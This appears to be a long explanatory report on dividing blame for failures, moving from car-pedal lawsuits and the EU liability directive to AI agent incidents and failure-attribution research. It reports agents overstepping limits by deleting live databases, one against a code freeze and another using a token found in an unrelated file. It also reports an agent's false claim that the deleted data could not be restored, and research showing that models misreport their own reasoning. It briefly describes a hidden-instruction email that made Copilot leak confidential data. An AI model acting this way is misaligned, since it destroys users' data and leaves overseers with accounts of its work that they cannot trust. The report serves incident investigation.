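The third step is easy for a six-day-old van but harder for an old car. Selna cites a Georgia case in which airbags failed to open in a vehicle with 50,000 miles on it. The plaintiffs lost because they had not ruled out other causes.

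The first step is the weak one because it usually depends on the driver's word. Nobody doubts that the wheel spun in the steering example, but a pedal dispute is about whether there was a malfunction at all. A driver's sincere statement is weak evidence of one, because drivers who press the wrong pedal usually believe they were braking.

Courts can let such a case go to a jury because, before a trial, a judge must assume that the plaintiff's evidence is true and ask whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff. New York courts later followed Jarvis in another Ford case. The driver testified that he had drunk only one glass of wine, that he had not touched the accelerator and that the brakes had failed. The court held that this testimony was enough for a trial, without deciding whether it was probably true.

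The doctrine helps plaintiffs less when the maker has good evidence that nothing went wrong. When a Hyundai airbag did not deploy in a crash, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2011) ruled against the driver because she had not rebutted the company's evidence that the airbag had worked as designed. A reliable record of how the driver used the pedals could give a carmaker a similar defense.

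Sotomayor wrote that Jarvis would have needed more scientific evidence if rescuers had found her unconscious and she had no memory of the crash and no witnesses. This rule makes sense if a driver's memory is good evidence of which pedal she pressed. But it gives a large advantage to drivers who remember the crash confidently, many of whom may be wrong, given the research on pedal errors.

A related problem is that a theory like Sero's can explain almost any such crash, because the fault it proposes leaves no trace. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, he offered a similar theory after a Ford Taurus hit a stone building and killed a passenger. The theory may have been right in one case and wrong in the other, and inspecting the wrecks could not show which.

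The doctrine is still defensible as a rule about who should lose when evidence is missing. If drivers had to name the exact fault, a maker could protect itself by building software that never recorded its failures. But the reason the evidence is missing matters. If a car never stored any data, its absence supports neither side's account. If a company has the data and refuses to hand them over, it is reasonable to suspect that they would hurt its case. It is much better for jurors to know what the data contain than to guess, and in Benavides they could hear what was in the file as well as that Tesla had held it all along.

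### Europe's new rules on disclosure and proof

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Older products stay under the old rules, so courts will use both sets of rules for years.

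According to Mondaq's *Defective by design*, an injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. They do not have to show that the maker was careless. Articles 9 and 10 are meant to make the three points easier to prove.

Under Article 9, once an injured person has presented enough to make the claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present the material in an understandable form, which would help someone facing thousands of error tickets. The duty to disclose also applies to the injured person, so a maker can ask for the driver's dashcam video if it needs the video to defend itself.

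Article 10 lists situations in which the court must presume part of the case:

| What the injured person shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The maker failed to disclose relevant evidence after a court order | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the harm | The product was defective |
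| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. For a car that speeds up while parking, the presumption about obvious malfunctions, such as an exploding bottle, may not help much, because the car has not malfunctioned if the driver was pressing the accelerator. The presumption in the last row is more promising for the driver, although the directive does not define how likely a defect has to be. A lenient court might accept the driver's sincere account and the program's complexity as enough, while a stricter one would want something like video of the brake lights.

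A presumption of this kind determines how a court rules when the evidence is insufficient, but it doesn't establish what the product did. Suppose a carmaker ignores an order to hand over a car's log, and the court presumes a defect and awards damages. The award may be fair, but an engineer who studies the crash still doesn't know which pedal the driver pressed and should record the cause as undetermined. If researchers counted such judgments as confirmed software failures, they would overstate how often software fails. Likewise, courts that applied the English presumption about computers to Horizon did not establish that Horizon was working.

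The directive states that software is a product, which was unclear under the 1985 rules. This includes AI systems, and it applies whether the software comes inside a machine or runs on the maker's servers. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A maker can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, or for failing to provide an update needed for safety, if it controls the updates.

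The directive treats shared blame differently than the Florida jury did. If a defect and a third party's mistake together cause an injury, the maker remains fully liable to the victim. A bystander in Benavides' position could therefore claim full compensation from the maker, which could then try to recover part of it from the driver. If the injured person was also at fault, as Ford said Jarvis was, the court can reduce or refuse the award.

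The directive covers only people, not companies, and only certain kinds of harm: death, injury, damage to private property, and loss of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses. A business whose AI agent deleted its customer database could not use the directive, and neither could a subpostmaster with a false shortfall, even if Britain were still in the EU. They would have to rely on contracts or other national laws.

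An EU directive takes effect through the laws of each member state. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives December 9, 2026 as the deadline for passing those laws. If a country is late, its courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but an injured person generally cannot use the directive itself against a private company.

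## How have people and companies divided the blame for AI agents' failures?

Disputes over AI agents have so far taken place mostly through company statements, leaks and customers' posts, without an independent inquiry like the one into Toyota's throttles. The two sides often agree on most of what happened but disagree about which condition to call the cause.

### Amazon's "user error"

In December 2025, a spending tracker for customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Amazon replied that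 the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

The two accounts mostly agree. The newspaper described what the agent did, and Amazon explained why it was able to do it. Amazon said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", and Kiro reportedly worked with the same permissions as the engineer. The agent could not have deleted the environment with narrower permissions, and the broad permissions would have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen another fix. The permissions and the agent's choice were therefore both but-for causes, so Amazon's statement conflicts with the newspaper's account only where it says "not AI".

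Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with an engineer working by hand, and called the involvement of AI a coincidence. The permissions would have let an engineer delete the environment too, but that doesn't show that an engineer would have chosen to. To support its argument, Amazon would need to compare how often engineers with such permissions make destructive changes with and without an agent. It said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but gave no figures.

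The "user" was Amazon's own engineer. Amazon also built and deployed Kiro, so blaming the user shifted responsibility from a product it sells to the way its staff had set it up. Amazon did not say whether the engineer who ran Kiro had also misconfigured the permissions. If somebody else had, the engineer may have been in what Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person is blamed for a failure they had little control over. The engineer reportedly didn't need a second person's approval. Amazon later made such reviews mandatory for access to live systems.

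Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorization before acting unless users configure it otherwise. So either the engineer approved the deletion, or someone had set Kiro to act without approval. The engineer would bear much more responsibility in the first case. Amazon's internal review of the outage should show which happened, but the company has not published it.

The two sides also disagreed about a second incident. Amazon called the claim that the incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

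In March 2026, after several outages of its shopping site, Amazon again blamed user error. In one outage, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to accept, because if the engineer would not have made the change without the advice, the advice was a but-for cause, along with the old wiki page and the engineer's failure to check it. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. The deletion could have been a correction or an attempt to protect the tools' reputation.

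### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted PocketOS's live database. The agent was part of Cursor, a code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The database was on servers belonging to Railway, a cloud hosting company.

The founder of PocketOS published his account the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume. To do so, it searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a program to give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. It sent Railway one request, and the live database was gone within nine seconds. Railway answered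 in a blog post (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

| Condition | Crane's account | Railway's account |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's decision | It deleted the volume on its own initiative, against written rules | Nobody told it to delete a database |
| The stored token | He made it for managing web domains, and nothing warned him that it could delete data | Narrower tokens existed, but the process did not make the choice obvious |
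| The deletion interface | One request deleted everything, with no confirmation | The request ran at once, although the same deletion in the dashboard had a 48-hour delay |
| The backups | Railway stored them in the same volume, so they disappeared too | Railway also kept copies elsewhere, and it recovered the data |

The agent's decision, the token and the interface were each necessary for the immediate deletion. The backup design only made the consequences worse. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old, so he spent the Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway restored the data a few days later, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

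Both sides have a point about the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers, but Abdelwahab lists tokens restricted to one workspace, or to one project and environment. Those restrictions only cover where a token works, though, and Crane needed a token that allowed only certain actions. If he was managing the live site's domains, even a token restricted to that environment might have been able to delete the site's data.

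The best evidence against the interface comes from another customer. Eleven days earlier, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, had reported on Railway's support forum deleting the wrong volume with the same command while trying to fix a conflict between two volumes. A Railway employee replied that the command deleted data immediately and permanently, as the documentation stated, and that the 48-hour delay applied only to the dashboard. So at least one Railway employee already knew that the command lacked this safeguard. After the PocketOS incident, Railway added the delay so that "a runaway script or an overeager agent" could not destroy data with one request (Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026)).

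Railway accepted part of the blame, but its accounts of the incident varied. Its spokesperson Sarah Bedell told a reporter that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions and called an old interface that lacked the delay (Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). This wording attributes both the agent and the token to the customer. The agent was the customer's, but the wording leaves out that Railway's own process had made a token with excessive powers the easiest one to create.

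Critics blamed Crane. Readers of Tom's Hardware asked why anyone would let an agent run a deletion command, or let it work near a live database at all. Crane had not knowingly given the agent that power, but he had left a working credential where it could read it. Others asked why a company whose customers depended on it had no recent backup with a different provider. This is the strongest criticism, because a separate backup would have limited the damage from almost any mistake by a person or a program.

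Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and the backup design, and put off the question of the model's responsibility. He pointed out that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive actions. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident. Without one, it is hard to judge whether a guardrail failed or had never covered this type of request.

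Short summaries can leave out nearly all of this. The AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, attributes the loss to an agent "misinterpreting a routine task" and doesn't mention the token or the missing delay.

Another developer, Alexey Grigorev, divided the blame very differently after a similar loss. In March 2026 he described an incident in which he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud infrastructure. A setup mistake on a new laptop made the live system look safe to delete, and the agent deleted it. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent". According to Chandler, Grigorev's remedies were more backups, regular tests of them, and protection against deletion, with no change to the agent. His case differs from Crane's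 because he had given the agent the commands that did the damage. But neither man was a neutral investigator, and their conclusions also reflect what each wanted to change.

### When an agent disregards an instruction

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company whose platform lets people build software by describing what they want. He had declared a code freeze, so nothing in the live system was supposed to change. The agent deleted the live database anyway, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune's report on his posts.

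The user had given the right instruction this time, so it is difficult to call the deletion user error. But nothing outside the model enforced Lemkin's freeze, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began separating development databases from live ones automatically, which protects live data even if the model doesn't follow the user's instructions. It also started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat.

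The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling back to an earlier version. He tried it anyway, and it worked. Lemkin concluded that AI systems "lie", but the false statement alone does not establish that, because the model may have generated a plausible answer without checking. Whether or not it was a lie, a user who believed it might have given up on data that could still be recovered, and an investigator should treat that loss as a separate failure from the deletion.

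OpenAI gave a more balanced account of a similar problem in July 2026, citing both the user's choice of settings and the model's error. Some users of its coding agent, Codex, had reported that the model GPT-5.6 deleted their files. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, who said this happened most often when the user had given the agent full access without a sandbox, a barrier that confines a program to certain files. In these cases, the model tried to change the setting that holds the location of the user's personal folder, and deleted that folder by mistake. OpenAI said that such deletions should not happen even in this unprotected mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

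### When the complaints were right

A less dramatic dispute begins when many users say a model has got worse. The maker can't easily tell whether they are right. Users may have started giving the model harder tasks, or may notice more mistakes after reading other people's complaints, much as car owners did after television reports.

In August 2025, many developers complained about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic confirmed in September that three separate faults had degraded them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system selected lower-quality responses too often. Anthropic's internal checks had missed these faults, and users' reports helped the company find them. Some users had suspected Anthropic of reducing quality deliberately, which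 it denied. The complaints were good evidence that something was wrong but much weaker evidence of the cause.

The inquiry also did not establish what caused any particular bad answer. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, quotes a notice that one bug had affected "a small percentage" of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 between August 5 and September 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of answers are normally bad, and that a bug affects 1% of requests and makes 40% of those answers bad. Out of 10,000 requests, the bug affects 100, and 40 of those get bad answers, ten of which would have been bad anyway. The other 9,900 requests get 990 bad answers. The bug therefore causes 30 of the 1,030 bad answers, or about 3%. A user who blamed it for one bad answer would usually be wrong, even though the bug was real.

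The same thing happened again in spring 2026, this time with Claude Code. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic had at first implied that users were largely to blame. The company rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. On April 23 it published its findings in Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes:

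| Introduced | Change | Effect | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Faster answers that users found less intelligent | April 7 |
| March 26 | Faulty update that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools | April 10 |
| April 16 | Instruction to write shorter responses | A 3% drop in one evaluation | April 20 |

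After the first change, most people left the setting alone, and Anthropic later called its choice of default "the wrong tradeoff". But Anthropic had announced the change inside the product, and anyone could switch back to high effort, so the company's decision could look like users choosing weaker answers.

The March 26 bug shows why a maker's failure to reproduce a fault is weak evidence against users. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. It passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. The company credited users who sent specific, reproducible examples.

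In October 2025, an OpenAI inquiry into Codex found several small faults but no single large one (Tibo, 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*). One small fault was a bug that could make the model switch languages in the middle of an answer, which affected under 0.25% of sessions. People were also using Codex with more connected tools, and performance fell when long sessions made the model repeatedly summarize and clear its conversation. Users' habits and the product's design plausibly both contributed to the problems.

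OpenAI's inquiry may also have missed a fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, the user johnzfitch describes tracing one that had been in Codex since October 1, and links to the fix that followed in January 2026. The account doesn't show how much of the earlier decline this fault explained. But the inquiry, like NASA's search of the Camry's code, could establish only that investigators had not found a large fault.

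### Is an agent's "confession" evidence?

After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent for an explanation. The agent replied with a dramatic apology, writing that it had guessed instead of checking and had "violated every principle" it had received. Crane presented this as a confession, with the agent "on the record, in writing". Replit's agent likewise wrote that it had panicked. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot.

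A language model answers such a question by generating new text based on the text available to it. That usually includes its instructions, the commands it ran, their results and the user's question, and may include reasoning it wrote before it acted. The model has no record of the internal calculations that led to the deletion. If its earlier reasoning is missing, it has to infer a motive from the actions, as an outsider would. Anthropic's March 26 bug created this situation. Claude continued to work after losing the reasoning behind its earlier steps.

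An investigator should therefore check each claim in a confession separately. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before sending the command, and a complete log of its actions would show whether that is true. It also wrote that it had "guessed" that the deletion would affect only staging. It may have done so, but the model could have inferred this explanation afterwards from what went wrong.

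One of the rules the agent quoted in its apology fits the incident poorly. The rule banned destructive "git commands", which are commands to a program that tracks versions of code, but the agent deleted the database through a request to Railway. The rule was clearly meant to prevent deletions like this one, although its wording doesn't cover them. An apology that accepts every charge can hide such a gap from people trying to write a better rule.

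The way a person asks the question also affects the answer. A user who has just lost a database is likely to ask in a way that assumes the agent was at fault, and a model trained to be helpful and agreeable may accept that assumption and apologize. If the apology is about as likely after a mistake caused by a misleading label as after a reckless guess, it does little to show which one happened.

Experiments give further reason to doubt a model's account of its own work. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it said it had added the ones and carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

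The reasoning a model writes before it answers can also be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

Models' reports about themselves are sometimes accurate, though. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey inserted a concept directly into a model's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. These experiments used models from 2024 and 2025 on artificial tasks, so they don't measure how often a current agent would be wrong when explaining a deleted database. They do show that a fluent explanation can be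 wrong without any sign of it in the text.

A model may fill gaps in its account of a failure with what would make sense, much as a driver who pressed the wrong pedal may sincerely remember braking. The driver's false memory usually shifts blame away from the driver, whereas an agent's apology tends to blame the agent itself. People are inclined to trust a statement against the speaker's interest because a person normally has a reason not to make one. An agent has no job to lose and pays no damages, so that reason for trusting a confession doesn't apply.

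An agent's explanation can still give investigators hypotheses to test. If the agent attributes the deletion to a guess about staging, they can look for that guess in the reasoning it wrote beforehand, or rerun the task with the environments clearly labeled and see whether the agent still deletes the volume.

### What 487 incidents can and cannot show

Individual cases reach the public because somebody chose to publicize them, and those choices also affect which cases end up in a collection. The largest recent collection that focuses on agents is *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026). Kumar, HN and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, court records and news reports. They found 602 candidates and merged duplicates into 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. Their employer sells security products for agents,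 which they acknowledge as a conflict of interest.

They separated cases in which somebody suffered real harm from those in which researchers only demonstrated that harm was possible:

| How the event became public | Records | With real harm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attack or attempted attack in ordinary use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 92 | 87 |
| Weakness reported to the maker or by a vendor | 199 | 2 |
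| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

In 336 of the records, a system based on generative AI took the action itself, and 81 of these (24%) involved real harm. The registry has no count of tasks that went well, and successful safeguards rarely make the news, so the 24% cannot be read as the rate of harm across all agent tasks, or even across all agent failures. The percentage also depends heavily on which publishers are included, rising to 31% without the website that supplied the most records and to 40% without the ten largest sources.

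The registry is also weak evidence that more autonomous agents are more dangerous. Among its 336 records, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants that act only on a user's request. But most of the assistant records report weaknesses that nobody had exploited. Among failures with no attacker, all four involving assistants caused harm, as did 13 of the 16 involving fully autonomous systems. Those numbers are far too small to show that assistants are worse, but they suggest that people seldom report an accident unless it did damage.

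The registry is more useful for showing what kinds of failure exist. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents. Every test involves an attacker, so none would reveal an agent that deletes a database while trying to fix a login problem. The registry's 92 failures without an attacker are good evidence that developers should also test for failures of this kind.

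The records are also of limited use for dividing blame. The label "agent acted" means that the agent took the consequential step, not that it was the main cause, and the researchers marked even the agent's role as debatable in 113 records. A second person checked all the labels but could see the first person's choices, so the check doesn't measure how often two people would independently agree. Most of the public sources lack information on whether safeguards held. The agent's access to tools is listed as "unknown" in all 487 records, although access was central to the dispute in both the Kiro and PocketOS cases.

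## What must be recorded to trace an agent's failure to its source?

Settling a dispute like the ones over Kiro and PocketOS would require records that outsiders rarely see. The most important is the trace, the step-by-step record of what an agent received, produced and did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that investigators also get documentation of the system and details of the tools it used.

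Suppose a customer, Ana Costa, asks an online shop's agent to change the delivery address on her order, and the agent changes the address on someone else's order. The activity log contains the inputs and outputs of the model and of the ordinary code around it. It would show whether Costa typed the wrong order number or the agent picked the wrong order from a correct list. The system documentation includes the model's version, its standing instructions and a history of changes. It might show that a developer had limited search results to one match the day before, so the model never saw Costa's order. The tool details cover what each tool can do, what state it was in and which errors it returned. They might show that the shop's software identified orders by their position in a list, and that the list had changed between the search and the update.

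In each version of the story, the shop ends up with the same wrong address on the same order, so an investigator can't tell from the damage alone which version is true. Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep the reasoning a model writes before it acts. That reasoning may contain a false assumption, which an investigator can check against the rest of the log.

Without such records, the cause can stay unclear even after the maker has fixed the problem. In 2025 researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public information whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's request, or had distinguished the two and followed the hidden instructions anyway.

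### Seeing a failure without finding its origin

How much of a trace does an investigator need? Zhu and Pu (2026), in *TelemetrySuffBench*, tested this with failures whose origin they knew, because they had planted it. They generated 312 runs of an agent system whose job was to update one record, such as a ticket or an order. In 96 runs nothing went wrong. In the other 216, a fault developed like this:

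1. One of nine components, such as the planner or the memory, passes on a reference to the wrong record. The reference is valid, so nothing breaks.
2. Some steps later, another component looks up the reference and gets the wrong record.
3. A tool updates that record without an error.
4. A final check finds that the result doesn't match the task.

Five language models acted as investigators: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max. They had to say whether a run contained a fault and at which step it began. Each model saw every run in six versions, two of which used the same reduced set of fields and share a row here:

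| What the models saw | Detection score | Exact origin found |
|---|---:|---:|
| The full trace | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Step types, statuses, links between steps, and tool inputs but not results | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |
| General fields that fit two common logging standards, OpenTelemetry and OpenInference | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |
| Step types, statuses and links only | 82.7–100% | 0% |
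| Every step, with its contents blacked out | 78.9–100% | 0.5% at most |

The detection score, F1, penalizes both missed faults and false alarms. Because 216 runs were faulty and only 96 were not, a model that reported a fault every time would have scored 2 × 216 ÷ (2 × 216 + 96), or about 82%. The lowest scores in the last two rows are therefore little evidence that the models could detect faults. The near-perfect detection in the second and third rows is genuine, but it hardly helped the models find the origin of the fault.

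With those reduced records, the models identified the wrong update itself as the source of the failure in 98% to 99% of the faulty runs. In the shop example, that would mean blaming the tool that saved the address, so a company acting on the diagnosis would repair a tool that had followed its instructions exactly.

For the two logging standards, Zhu and Pu included only fields with a direct, general equivalent in the standards, but a company can record more. The standards' poor result is a reason to be wary of minimal logs, but it doesn't prove that software using these standards can't keep the necessary evidence.

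### Which fields carry the evidence?

Zhu and Pu then took 216 of the runs, 144 of them faulty, and removed one type of information at a time. When they removed the content of decisions, meaning which reference a component had chosen, every model's success at finding the origin fell to zero. In 98% of cases, the models blamed the later step where the system looked up the reference.

The models also did worse without provenance, the information that connects a reference to an actual record, for example that "order B" means order 5512. They found between 9% and 66% of the origins without it, compared with 40% to 100% from full traces. Removing the tools' inputs and outputs did little harm, and four of the five models did at least as well without them. The extra detail about later steps may have obscured the earlier mistake.

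This suggests that the shop should record which order the agent chose, which list it chose from and what the order number referred to. Another message confirming that the update succeeded would add little.

The result for decisions partly reflects the design, since Zhu and Pu put the only distinguishing clue in the decisions. They got the same result with a second type of fault, in which a component accepts evidence it should have questioned. GPT-5.6 Sol found the origin in 92% of 25 such runs, and in none when the decisions were missing. The test that best resembles a real investigation used 218 failures that arose naturally in other agent systems. The five models found the decisive step in only 10% to 24% of these cases with the contents visible, and in none with the contents blacked out. Keeping the contents is necessary, but real failures are much harder to trace than planted ones even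 with a good record.

### When two causes leave the same trace

The faulty runs came in pairs with the same task and outcome but different origins. Removing certain fields made the two traces in each pair identical, character for character. The remaining record therefore cannot show where the failure originated, and an investigator who sees only that record can do no better than guess.

The same thing can happen in a dispute between a user and a maker. Suppose the shop's log contains only the command to change the address on order 5512. Costa may have typed 5512 by mistake, or she may have typed 5521 and the agent changed the number. The log would be the same either way, just as a car's recorder can record the same reading for a pressed pedal and a false pedal signal. If the investigator's form offers only "user" and "agent", the investigator has to blame one of them without knowing what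 Costa typed. The form must also allow "cannot tell", which shows the company which field to record next time.

Allowing that answer isn't enough to make an AI investigator use it. Zhu and Pu's instructions told the models to report insufficient evidence when the trace did not support a single origin. When little information remained, no model named one. When the paired traces were identical but still full of detail, the results were very different:

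| Model | Named an origin anyway | After instructions to rule out alternatives first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% |

The stricter instructions also raised the share of answerable cases that GPT-5.6 Sol declined to answer from 24% to 34%. An investigator using such a model should test it on some traces with known origins and some with no identifiable origin, because a confident diagnosis may reflect the model's tendencies more than the evidence.

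### How well do readers of traces do?

Research on failure attribution, the task of identifying the party, component or step that caused a failed run, took shape with a collection called Who&When. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes its 184 failures, drawn from 127 systems in which several agents work together. For each failure, three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

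At the time, the best method for identifying the agent was to have GPT-4o read the whole log at once, which was correct in 53.5% of cases. The best method for identifying the step was to have it read one step at a time, which was correct in 14.2% of cases, barely better than the average of about 12% from choosing steps at random.

Some of those failures were hard to trace because the logs contained what the agents produced but not everything they had received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that developers couldn't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When cases from outputs alone. They built TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failures with complete traces. Their best method for reading a fixed record found the responsible component in 66% of cases and the responsible step in 30%. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, the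 same method found the component in 54% and the step in 17%. Only the record changed, so this is good evidence that fuller logs help.

Scores on the two collections are not directly comparable, because each collection defines the decisive step differently. Suppose an agent invents an order number at step 3, and a second agent whose job is to check it misses the error at step 5. Under the Who&When definition, step 3 is decisive. Chen and colleagues would choose step 5, because the run could still have recovered until then. Both steps are but-for causes, and each definition selects one by convention. A company could therefore pick the definition that puts the decisive step in another company's component.

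By late 2026, accuracy had improved a lot, though unevenly. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to map which steps relied on information from earlier ones, then followed errors along those links. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a much simpler program to rank steps by the words and character patterns in them. Both papers also used Who&When Pro, a larger collection in which researchers planted the errors.

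| Collection | Type of failure | Method | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Who&When | Natural | Zhang and colleagues | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Natural | Deng and colleagues | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Chen and colleagues | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | Duan and colleagues | 27.1% |
| Who&When Pro | Planted | Deng and colleagues | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro | Planted | Duan and colleagues | 90.9% |

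Deng and colleagues also identified the right agent in 72.3% of the Who&When cases. Better models explain part of the progress since 2025. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply asked recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to find the step that caused the failure. The models found it in 43% to 52% of short logs, which averaged nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of long ones, which averaged 29. The scores for long logs are all multiples of 1/28, so they are probably based on just 28 logs, in which case one more correct answer would raise a score by 3.6 percentage points.

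The 90.9% is impressive but is weak evidence of how well the program would work in real disputes. Duan and colleagues found that it still located 86.8% of the planted errors when the content words were masked. It may have been detecting differences in form between the planted errors and the surrounding text, which natural errors may not show. On agent systems missing from its training data, the program found 49.0% of the planted errors, slightly fewer than the 49.4% it would have found by always choosing the last step.

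### How far do people agree?

All these scores measure agreement with a label, and for natural failures the label is a human judgment. *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 204 failures of agents that operate desktop programs through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Two researchers labeled each failure separately and chose exactly the same step in 85.8% of cases before any discussion. That figure may overstate how well people agree independently, because the annotators all belonged to the research team and could see a machine's proposed diagnosis, which may have pulled them toward the same answer.

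Annotators had more difficulty with the other collections. For TraceElephant, their first labels scored 0.72 for agreement on the component and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The three Who&When experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They spent 84 hours in total, almost half an hour per failure, so it would be impractical for a company with thousands of failed runs to have people read them all.

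Annotators can mislabel a failure, so an AI investigator may be right when it disagrees with their label or wrong when it matches. For a serious incident, it would be sensible to have two people read the trace without seeing each other's answer or the AI's, and to report any disagreement.

### Was it the user?

Most of this research can't resolve a dispute between a user and a maker, because it chooses among agents or their components. Who&When identifies which agent failed, so "the user" is never a possible answer. The desktop study classes ambiguous or incorrect tasks as external problems, along with errors in the test's scoring. Ten of the 204 failures were labeled external. Another 20 involved impossible tasks and were labeled as the agent's fault, because it tried them instead of reporting that they were impossible.

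Researchers label user errors in work based on tau-bench, a test in which an agent handles customer service requests. A second language model plays the customer and follows written instructions, for example to exchange a particular item. Because those instructions are recorded, an evaluator can compare what the customer was meant to ask for with what it asked for.

Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026), in *J-tau*, made a Japanese version covering airline, retail and phone support. GPT-5.6 Sol acted as the judge and attributed each failed run to the agent, the simulated customer or the test itself. The totals for two agents were:

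| Model acting as the agent | Failed runs | Agent | Simulated customer | Test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GLM-5.2 | 85 | 34 | 43 | 8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 89 | 60 | 19 | 10 |

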